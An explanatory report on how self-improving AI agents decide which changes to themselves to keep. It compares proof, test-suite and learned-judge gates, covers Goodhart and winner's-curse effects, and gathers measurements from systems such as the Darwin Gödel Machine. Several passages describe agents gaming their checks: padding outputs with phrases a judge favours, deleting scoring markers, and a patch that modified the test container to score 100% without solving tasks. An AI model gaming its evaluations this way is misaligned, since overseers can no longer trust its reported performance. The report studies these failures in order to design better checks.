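# Accepting an AI System's Changes to Itself by External Checks Instead of Learned Judges

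## How an AI system changes itself, and what decides whether a change is kept

A self-improving AI system changes parts of itself to do its work better. Most current examples are agents, which combine a language model with ordinary program code that gives the model instructions and tools, such as a command line or access to a database, and runs it through a task step by step. Engineers have long improved such software by hand, trying a new instruction or a better tool and keeping it if the results improved. In a self-improvement loop, a model proposes the changes and an automatic procedure decides which to keep. That decision can be based on another model's opinion, or on tests, measurements or a mathematical proof. The basis for the decision matters because the loop may repeat it hundreds of times without a person reviewing each case.

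*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the term "gate" for the step that decides whether a change is kept. The practice of holding back a software change until measured evidence supports it is older. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) traces it to deployment engineering, the work of releasing new versions safely. Deployment engineers assumed that a human had written the change. Newer methods let a model write it, but they mostly assume that whatever checks the change can be trusted.

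### One round of the loop

Suppose an airline runs an agent that handles refund requests, and its logs show several conversations that ran out of time before the refund went through. The proposer, which here is the agent itself, reads those logs and drafts a new line for its prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation). The line tells the agent to issue the refund at once if the fare is refundable. A program then replays 50 stored requests, once with the current version (the incumbent) and once with the new version (the candidate), and compares the final booking database with the correct one. The incumbent gets 31 right and the candidate 36. The gate accepts a candidate only if it beats the incumbent, so the new line is kept and the candidate becomes the incumbent for the next round.

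The 36 is a proxy score. It stands in for the change's true value, which is how well the change serves the airline's purposes, including those the program doesn't check. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating checking programs automatically, gives the example of a refund task in which the agent must also obtain confirmation before paying the money back and report afterwards. Both duties are in the company's policy but not in the text of the task. If this airline has the same policy, the new line has made the agent worse and the gate has accepted it, which is a false accept. If the proposer instead drafted the opposite line, telling the agent to ask for confirmation first, the extra exchange could push a few more conversations past the time limit and lower the score to 29. The gate would then reject a change the airline would have wanted, which is a false reject.

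A false reject leaves the agent unchanged, but after a false accept, every later candidate builds on a worse version and is compared with it, unless someone has kept the old one. Which error is more common depends on the check. The generated verifiers in *Veritas* erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. However, they judged single pieces of work, and when a gate compares two totals, such errors can lead to either a false accept or a false reject.

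A prompt line is about the smallest thing a loop can edit. The loop can also rewrite tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and how to call it, or add skills, which are stored procedures that the agent looks up and reuses. It can change the scaffold, the program code around the model that controls what the model sees, how often it tries and what happens after an error. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its scaffold, mainly its tools, while still working on a task. Finally, a loop can retrain the weights, the numbers inside the model. A person can read a new prompt line before it takes effect and delete it afterwards, but nobody can read a change in weights that way, so the gate has to rely almost entirely on the model's behaviour.

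### From proofs to benchmark scores

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described the earliest and strictest acceptance rule in this line of work. A program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its starting code contains axioms about the hardware, the rewards, the environment and the code itself, along with a searcher that tries out pairs of a rewrite and a proof. The proof must show that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is, where utility is the expected sum of rewards from the present to the end of the machine's life. Because the value of leaving the program alone already includes every better rewrite that the unchanged program might find later, the proof also shows that waiting is not worthwhile.

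Such a machine must skip any change it cannot prove is an improvement, which rules out nearly all improvements to real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that whether an extra testing tool helps a coding agent depends on how its model was trained and what else the agent has to work with. The same tool may confuse an agent with a different setup. Their system therefore tests changes by experiment instead of requiring proof. It starts from a single coding agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor, built around a language model whose weights never change. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A diagnosing step reads the parent's logs and describes one improvement in a software ticket, which the parent then implements in its own code. The system tests the resulting child on ten benchmark coding tasks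 to see whether it works at all, then on 50 more, and on up to 200 for the strongest. On SWE-bench, the main benchmark, each task is a reported problem in an open-source project, and tests decide whether the agent's fix solves it.

The resulting changes were ordinary and sensible. The agent changed its file editor to show selected lines instead of whole files, and it began to make several attempts and choose among them. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, lists another change, which was to keep a record of what earlier versions had tried and why it failed.

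Short descriptions tend to get the acceptance rule slightly wrong. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, in a 2026 post on a successor system, summarise it as keeping the version that passes more tests. That fits SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, better: there, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, the best agent becomes the editor for the next round. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every child that compiles and can still edit code, however badly it scores. The score does its work later, when the system draws the next parent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, print a formula for a similar mechanism, in which an agent's weight in the draw is

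1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children),

where the midpoint is the average of the three best scores so far. An agent level with the midpoint and without children has a weight of 0.5, and one 20 percentage points lower has 0.12. Once the stronger agent has four children its weight falls to 0.10, and the weaker one becomes slightly more likely to get the next turn.

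A loop of this kind can tolerate false accepts because a bad child doesn't overwrite anything. It also recovers some changes that a stricter gate would have wrongly rejected for good. In the SWE-bench run, the score fell below the parent's at rounds 4 and 56, but both times the same line later produced an agent better than all its predecessors.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The same tasks also steered the search, so we can't tell from this score alone whether the agent became better in general or was only fitted to those tasks. The transfer tests are stronger evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.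 Zhang and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 200 SWE-bench tasks. It solved 59.5% of them with the evolved scaffold and 19.0% with the original. Much of the improvement therefore looks real, although how much of it carries over seems to depend on the test.

This approach assumes, as the paper openly states, that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For every agent in a finished run, they compared the score that had guided the search with the best result among that agent's descendants. High-scoring agents often had disappointing descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

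Their own system therefore ranks an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the share of tests passed by the agent and its descendants combined. An agent that passed 4 of 10 tests, with children that passed 8 and 9 of 10, scores 21 of 30. It outranks an agent that passed 6 of 10 but whose children passed 5 and 4, for a total of 15 of 30. This measure's correlation with later success was 0.78 when each estimate was weighted by the number of tests behind it. Without the weighting, its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine shrinks to 0.51 against 0.41, though on Polyglot the lead stays wide either way. At the end, the system returns the agent with the highest score on a pessimistic reading of its record, so an agent that passed 45 of 50 tests is chosen over one that passed three of three.

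The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored slightly higher than the older Darwin Gödel Machine and used less than half the processor time. Both started from the same agent, which scored 40% on a set of 60 tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% in 517 processor-hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% in 1,231, a difference of two tasks. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent scored 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor.

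HyperAgents lets the loop edit more of the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed diagnosing step written by people, but in HyperAgents the procedure that proposes changes is part of the editable program. An agent can therefore rewrite how it looks for improvements, and some agents gave themselves a memory and a log of past results. As before, a child enters the archive if it runs, and scores influence which agents become parents. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method outside coding. In one task, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a given paper, and median accuracy on unseen papers over five runs rose from 0 to 71%. The first agent scored 0 only because it failed to answer in the required format, so a fairer baseline is the 63% scored by an existing hand-built reviewer.

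HyperAgents gives its agents a lot of freedom, but they cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they also cannot change how parents are chosen. Zhang and colleagues say these limits are partly meant to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation.

### Deterministic, external and sealed

"Objective" is a vague description of a check, so this report uses three more precise terms: deterministic, external and sealed. A check is deterministic if code and data fix its verdict, so that the same input always gets the same verdict. It is external if the agent being judged did not write it and cannot change it. It is sealed if it is external and the agent also cannot see its cases or scores. Every sealed check is therefore external, but otherwise having one of these properties is little indication that a check has the others.

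The most common trap is a test suite in the agent's own repository. It runs the same way every time and gives a clear pass or fail, but the agent can edit the tests along with the code. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) compares the results of agent-written checks with those of an evaluation hidden from the agent, and finds that agents can improve their results on their own checks without improving on the hidden evaluation. The Gödel machine is a related but unusual case. Its proof check is fully deterministic, but the machine may also rewrite its proof searcher if the current searcher first proves that the rewrite is useful.

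Whether a check is external depends on where it runs as well as who wrote it. According to *Veritas*, an exploit that solved no tasks scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. The official checker ran its tests inside a container that the agent's patch could modify, then accepted the output as valid. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Sakana AI saw agents delete the markers that a scoring function relied on.

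The Darwin Gödel Machine also shows that information about an external check can leak into the system being tested. While a coding agent works on a SWE-bench task, it does not see the tests that will grade it, but the diagnosing step does. That step's instructions, reprinted in the appendix of *Hyperagents*, include the private tests and their results, along with a request for improvements that are not specific to any one problem. Information about the grading tests therefore reaches the next version of the agent, and that request is the only safeguard against fitting the agent to them. HyperAgents keeps a further set of tasks hidden from its agents and uses it only for the final measurement. Researchers can use this holdout to check whether the gains are real, but it is not used to accept or reject changes while the loop runs.

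A check can also be external and still be a learned judge, meaning a trained model whose output serves as the score. One example is a language model that runs on a separate server, can be sealed, and grades work by criteria the agent never sees. Engineers can set such a model to give almost exactly the same output each time for the same input, but its grades still come from weights learned in training, which no one can inspect as they could a written rule.

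### Why anyone uses a learned judge

Most designers would probably use a test suite if they could, but often they can't. Iacob and colleagues write that no script can check whether prose is well written, and that a system can't improve itself on such tasks under a fixed benchmark. HyperAgents avoids this problem in paper review only because a conference had already decided on every paper in the set, so a program can count matches with those decisions. A loop that writes new papers has no past decisions to match. A language model can score such a paper in seconds, and the gate can run on that score alone.

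Learned judges can help even where tests exist. Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a learned reviewer to the test suite for coding. Running the tests requires an agent to work through a whole task, whereas the reviewer takes one query and can flag code that passes but would be hard to maintain. They report a higher pass rate on unseen tasks with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than the best earlier method. To restrain the reviewer, they freeze it between checkpoints and replace it only when a challenger does reliably better on a fixed set of examples with known answers.

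Their largest gains came in paper writing, where no test exists. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from one of the system's writers, compared with 21.8% for a writer from a search with a fixed evaluator and a similar budget. All four reviewers are learned judges, and they hardly agree with one another. One accepted 2% of the papers by the system's writer, and another accepted 81%.

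## Why choosing by score favours the score's errors

The four automated reviewers of the Red Queen Gödel Machine's papers disagree too widely for all of them to be accurate. A gate that keeps high-scoring proposals favours such errors, since a proposal can score highly by being good or by being overrated. The accepted proposals' scores are therefore too high on average, even if the judge has no overall bias and nobody is trying to cheat. Because the gate selects high scores instead of averaging all of them, the errors don't cancel out as they do when someone averages many measurements.

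### The best of 100 candidates

Treat a proposal's score as the sum of two parts:

score = true value + error

Suppose the incumbent has a true value of 0, and the proposals' true values are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores each proposal at its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. If the proposer makes 100 proposals and the gate keeps the highest-scoring one, that proposal scores about 3.5 on average, but its true value averages only about 1.8.

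Each part has a variance of 1, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for dividing such a score between value and error:

expected true value = average value + (score − average score) × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

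When the errors and the true values have equal variance, half of the best candidate's score of 3.5 is true value. If the errors are three times as large, their variance is 9 and only a tenth of the score is true value. The best candidate then scores about 7.9 but is worth about 0.8. A judge without errors would have picked one worth 2.5. Compared with the equal-variance case, the score is more than twice as high, but the chosen change is worth less than half as much.

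Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to language models that write several answers and return the one with the highest score.

The example also assumes that half of the proposer's candidates are improvements. An average candidate value of −1 seems more realistic for an agent that already works well. In that case, the noisier judge's pick scores 6.9 but is worth −0.2, so the gate would accept it and the agent would get slightly worse.

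### When more candidates stop helping

A larger batch still helps, though inefficiently, but this depends on the errors being both normal and independent of the true values. With the noisier judge and proposals whose true values average 0, going from 100 to 10,000 proposals raises the top proposal's score from 7.9 to 12.2 and its true value from 0.8 to 1.2.

Normal distributions produce very few extreme errors. Suppose instead that one proposal in 1,000 triggers a fault in the judge that adds between 50 and 500 points to its score. Among 100 proposals, there is only a 10% chance that any will trigger it. Among 10,000, about ten will, and the gate will pick the one with the largest bonus. Differences of a point or two in true value hardly affect which proposal wins, so the winner is worth no more on average than a proposal drawn at random.

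Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assuming the error is independent of the true value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value of proposals above the score threshold falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises, so selection gains nothing. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising.

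Kwa and colleagues also checked which case applied to two small reward models, which are trained to score text as a person would. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, including those that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores, and only on text that the chat model would almost never write. This suggests light tails for those models, but the researchers caution that future sources of reward may behave differently. They also doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice.

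Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. For normal distributions, the share of a high score that is true value becomes

(variance of value + covariance) / (variance of value + variance of error + 2 × covariance)

where the covariance is negative if the judge tends to overrate bad changes. The share stays positive if the true values vary more than the errors, which is the case their proof covers. If the errors vary more, it can turn negative. With errors three times as large as before and a correlation of −0.5 between error and value, the best of 100 candidates scores 6.6 and is worth about −0.5. The refund agent's new prompt line, which skipped the customer's confirmation, was a change of this kind, and the more strongly a gate selects for speed, the more such lines it will collect.

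### How many accepted changes are good

Many gates accept or reject proposals one at a time. Suppose 10% of proposals are real improvements, and the judge accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 proposals, 100 are good and 900 are bad. The judge accepts 80 of the good ones and 180 of the bad ones, so only 80 of the 260 accepted changes, or 31%, are improvements.

The table varies one assumption at a time.

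| Per 1,000 proposals | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| The judge accepts every good change | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| The judge accepts 10% of bad changes instead of 20% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Only 2% of proposals are improvements | 16 | 196 | 8% |
| Each proposal gets up to three tries | 99 | 439 | 18% |

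When improvements are rare, reducing false accepts helps much more than reducing false rejects. For nine out of ten accepted changes to be good, this judge could accept no more than 1% of bad changes. The judge also becomes less useful as the agent gets better, because easy improvements run out and a smaller share of proposals is good.

An agent can still improve when only a low share of its changes are good, because the 80 improvements add up if most of the bad changes do nothing. But if a typical bad change does as much harm as a good one helps, the 180 bad changes outweigh the 80 good ones and the agent gets worse.

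### What changes when the choice repeats

The last row assumes that each of the three tries gets an independent verdict, which gives a bad change a 49% chance of getting through at least once, compared with 20% on a single try. Real loops often give the proposer more help than that. In the system described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), one language model drafts changes to a prompt and another grades them. When the grader rejects a draft, its objections go back to the drafting model, which can revise up to three times and keeps the earlier objections in its context. This helps it repair real faults, but Wahi points out that the drafts can also converge on what satisfies the grader instead of what improves the task results. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes the general risk that a proposer able to anticipate the gate can optimise for passing it.

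Grading each answer several times and averaging the scores reduces random error. Averaging nine independent gradings cuts the error's standard deviation from 3 to 1, which brings the 0.8 in the earlier example back up to 1.8. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all nine gradings share, such as when a judge always adds half a point for every confident claim in an answer.

In a loop, such an error pushes successive changes in the same direction. Once the gate has accepted a change that adds confident claims, the next proposals build on it, and those that add even more such claims again have an advantage. Regrading the current version would expose a score that was high by chance, but it doesn't expose this error because the judge inflates the score in the same way again.

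*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) describes a simulation in which one small network was trained to write sequences of four symbols and another to judge them. The judge kept learning from the writer's output. Only 4,096 sequences are possible, so Sarr could calculate the true quality exactly. In most of the five runs, true quality stopped rising after the first round, while the judge's score rose until the end.

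Averaging three or five judges raised the mean final quality from 1.59 to 1.75. Sarr attributes this gain to the disappearance of one bad run, since the good runs reached the same ceiling as before. Updating the judge once for every ten writer updates raised the mean to 1.91, and continually correcting the judge with the true quality raised it to 2.21. Keeping the judge fixed raised it only to 1.61. The experiment used tiny networks and no language, so the ranking of these remedies may not carry over to real agents.

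### Goodhart's law and the measured curves

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency (2019)*, an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, recounts four ways this can happen, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished in 2018. A judge that favours long answers can illustrate all of them:

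- Regressional: length and quality go together only loosely, so some of the longest answers are just long. This is the effect in the example of the 100 candidates.
- Extremal: longer answers were better among the judge's training examples, but selection produces answers far longer than any of those, where the relationship no longer holds.
- Causal: well-informed writers wrote more, so length went along with quality without causing it. Adding words doesn't add information.
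- Adversarial: the system under evaluation actively manipulates the score, for example by padding its answers because it has worked out that the judge rewards length.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the effect in language models. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

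They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, and two formulas fitted the gold curves well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

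Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, so picking the best of 100 answers gives a d of 1.9. The constant α describes how useful the proxy is at first, and β describes how quickly its errors reduce that usefulness as d grows. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. A curve that peaks at 100 samples returns to zero only at about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested its predictions up to 60,000.

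Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point had only the same effect as stopping early. The formula for normal, independent errors can't produce a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal effect.

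The main weakness of this design is that the gold model is itself a learned model. The experiment therefore can't detect errors that the gold and proxy models share, or differences between the gold model's scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

### What later work confirmed and revised

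*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that for best-of-n and a class of similar methods, the true reward can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. They call a rise followed by a fall inevitable, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)* repeats the claim, but the theorem also allows a steady rise, a steady fall, or a fall followed by a rise. The theorem is still useful when the reward rises and then falls, because a designer with some true ratings can search for the single peak and stop there.

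Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one by treating the problem much like the example above, as a choice among normally distributed candidates. The achievable gain grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Optimising much beyond K = log M gains nothing and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data helps very slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score for their smallest proxy. A rule using log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the slow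 growth is better established than the exact formula.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how well it works under selection. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of judge for short stories, one that writes out its reasoning before the verdict and one that gives only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of story pairs, but in seven of eight settings the gold model gave higher ratings to the writer trained with the verdict-only judge.

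This ranking is uncertain because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and the gold model was itself a verdict-only judge from the same model family. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the verdict-only side in 42, which is close to chance. Comparing the reasoning judges with each other avoids some of these problems. In a single experiment, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

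Raychev and colleagues confirmed that larger judges generally train better writers, even when the judge is already larger than the writer. Their results on the writer's size are harder to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that a larger writer peaked at about the same distance from its start as a smaller one. With the reasoning judges, a writer with 8 billion parameters peaked around training step 130, and one with 4 billion around step 320. Training steps and distance are different measures, so both findings could be right.

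Replacing the judge from time to time should help, but with diminishing returns. In Gao and colleagues' formula, training a fresh proxy k times along the way adds β × d × log k to the final score, so going from one proxy to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. Gao and colleagues hadn't tested this prediction, but according to the survey on reward hacking, later work by Wolf and colleagues also found shrinking gains from repeated retraining.

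### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true measure. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. It is hackable if there are two policies A and B, meaning two ways of behaving, for which

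proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B)

The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a plan that scores higher on it is never worse overall. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

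Few proxies meet this standard. If the policies include every way of acting partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true measure does, or if one of the two measures gives every policy the same score. Less trivial unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, such as the limited number of candidates a gate compares. But to recognise such a proxy, its designers would need to know how the true measure ranks the candidates, and they would then have little need for a proxy.

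The definition is also very cautious, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if no realistic search would ever find the offending pair. *Correlated Proxies (2024)* instead counts a result as reward hacking only if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true value than the policy it started from. This fits a gate better, because the starting policy corresponds to the incumbent. By this definition, the candidate that scored 7.9 and was worth 0.8 is not a case of reward hacking, but the one that scored 6.9 and was worth −0.2 is. A related term, verifier gaming, means that the proposer raises a score by exploiting the check's errors instead of by raising the true value, whether or not it intends to. The term applies regardless of how the change turns out.

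### Why a learned judge's errors are easier to find

The same arithmetic applies to judges that aren't language models. A test suite that covers only part of a task also produces a score that combines true value with error, and a gate that selects changes by that score will favour those that do well on the covered part. The effect depends on how large the errors are, how they relate to true value, and how easily a proposer can find changes that trigger them.

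Learned judges do badly on the last point, partly because their errors tend to be consistent, so a trick that worked once will probably work again and the next version can build on it. A proposer can also often exploit these errors through wording alone. To exploit a test suite, it usually has to find a particular behaviour that the tests miss, but a judge that reads text may score a change higher for its tone, tidy structure or a reassuring comment, which a language model can easily produce.

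If the proposer and the judge come from the same model, they may also share errors, and the proposer may naturally write the kind of text that the judge overrates. Suppose the judge therefore accepts 50% of bad changes instead of 20%. In the earlier example, only 15% of accepted changes would then be good, even though the judge is just as accurate as before on other proposers' changes.

There is little direct evidence for such sharing. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their judges may have kept preferences from the models they started from, but they did not test this. They found that in one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a writer model began with the same line. The writer, its judge and the gold model that gave it this rating all came from one model family, and no humans rated the stories.

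## What goes wrong when a language model does the judging

Most of the experiments above used small reward models, often with another model standing in for the true value. Wahi reports on prompt-editing loops that he ran on real work for several months in 2026. Most of the agents reviewed contracts or checked them against company policy. He also used a separate loop to try to improve a judge that rates code quality.

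Wahi used ten test suites with 9 to 100 cases each, most with fewer than 20. All his models came from one proprietary family, and each pass rate comes from one run. He is the only author, and outsiders can't rerun the experiments because the systems are internal. He recorded failures as he came across them during other work, so we can't estimate from his report how common each kind is. Several of the eleven kinds of failure he lists came from faulty test software or wrong labels, but others came from the judge itself.

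In the code suite, the judge and human experts rated the same code on a five-point scale. One service reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, which eventually crashes the program. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its naming, while the expert gave it 1. A library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error also got a 4, and the judge described its error handling as defensive. Wahi considers this case the most revealing. The judge correctly identified the error-handling code but counted a fault as a strength, so telling it to check the code more carefully would probably not help.

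The judges could also be too strict. One contract clause contained an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent correctly flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon. In another case, the judge rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a particular phrase.

A proposer can exploit a judge's preference for certain phrases. In one loop, the proposer changed the prompt so that the agent began every explanation with a fixed preamble full of words the judge favoured. The score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi says the agent had become no better at finding faults, but he gives no accuracy figures. This is verifier gaming, but it isn't reward hacking in the stricter sense used earlier, because the agent didn't get worse.

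Another judge in Wahi's system read each proposed prompt change before the agent was tested with it. Six of the changes it approved lowered the agent's pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge saw only the text of each change, which doesn't show how the agent will behave with it.

### Attempts to repair the judge

Wahi tried five times to bring the code judge's scores closer to the reference scores for 54 code directories. He counts six rounds, but the first only measured the original prompt.

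| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Directories | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | A maximum score for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | A maximum score for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
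| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last change helped, and it didn't alter the scoring rules. Wahi attributes this to the fact that a language model writes from left to right, so if the score comes first, the reasons that follow can only justify it.

The final judge matched only three more of the 54 directories than the original one. Wahi reports a rise from 42.6% to 51.9%, but that is measured from the worst round. Senior engineers had scored 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to match those engineers scored the other 39, so the table mostly measures how well one model agrees with another.

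The same weakness complicates another of Wahi's findings. A judge prompt tuned on 15 directories agreed exactly with the human scores on 80% of them, but exact agreement was only 51.9% across all 54. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting the prompt to those 15 examples. That is plausible, but the other directories also had model-made scores, which could explain part of the gap.

Rewording a judge's prompt may still help, even though four attempts with one judge failed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) keeps the judge model fixed and uses an automatic search to rewrite its instructions, based on a small set of agent runs with known outcomes. As the title indicates, the resulting instructions make the judge less likely to credit failed runs. *Veritas* describes a similar loop that edits the system for generating checking programs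 and keeps an edit only if it improves agreement with official labels on a separate set of tasks. Only 4 of 32 edits passed, and two of those added general principles for checking. Such improvements seem possible but uncommon, and finding them requires labelled examples.

When labels are available, a judge improved with them may not need a language model. *JET* (2026) describes a judge that predicts how much of a task an agent has completed and uses labelled tasks to improve its own code and instructions. On partly completed tasks, its average error was about a quarter lower than that of a judge with fixed instructions, although the fixed judge was more accurate on complete failures. A version that ran only the improved code, without a language model, had an average error of 0.1153 on held-back tasks, against 0.1168 for the full judge, so much of what the judge had learned from the labels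 could be written as ordinary rules.

### Measuring how far to trust a judge

De Wang and Peng Qi, who wrote *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, propose measuring a judge before relying on it. They define verifier strength as the Matthews correlation between a check's pass-or-fail verdicts and those of a trusted reference check. It is calculated from four counts:

strength = (A × D − B × C) / √((A + B) × (A + C) × (B + D) × (C + D))

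Here A is the number of good runs the judge accepts, B the failed runs it accepts, C the good runs it rejects, and D the failed runs it rejects. A strength of 1 means the verdicts agree perfectly with the reference, and 0 means they carry no information about it.

Plain accuracy can hide a useless judge. If 90 of 100 runs are good, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its strength is 0. (The formula gives zero divided by zero for such a judge, which by convention counts as 0.)

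Wang and Qi tested a language-model judge on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and changes records in a database. The reference check mainly compared the final database with the correct one. The agent attempted 20 tasks four times each, and 38 of the 80 runs were good. The judge accepted 30 of these and 4 of the 42 failed runs. Its strength was therefore

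(30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) = 0.70

The 12 wrong verdicts came from only three tasks, each misjudged in all four runs, so the result depends heavily on which tasks were in the test. Wang and Qi accounted for this by resampling whole tasks, which gave a plausible range of 0.36 to 1.00 for the strength.

Two checks with similar strength can make different mistakes. A program that compared the agent's actions with a reference list had a strength of 0.67. It accepted 21% of failed runs and rejected 12% of good ones, compared with 10% and 21% for the language model. Wang and Qi therefore recommend limiting false accepts separately, because only false accepts let a worse change through. With 20 tasks, however, the difference between the two checks could be due to chance.

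### A gate that always gave the same score

Wang and Qi found a more complete failure in a different judge on their platform. Before the platform fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new examples), this judge scores the diversity of the training data from 0 to 1. It is instructed to reward data drawn from many tasks and penalise data dominated by a few. Its input even includes the share of examples that come from the most common task.

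In the deployed setting, the judge gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, no matter how unbalanced the data were. It gave the same score when the researchers removed every mention of balance from the prompt. Nobody had noticed because the judge always returned a plausible number rather than an error. Wang and Qi call this silent gate collapse.

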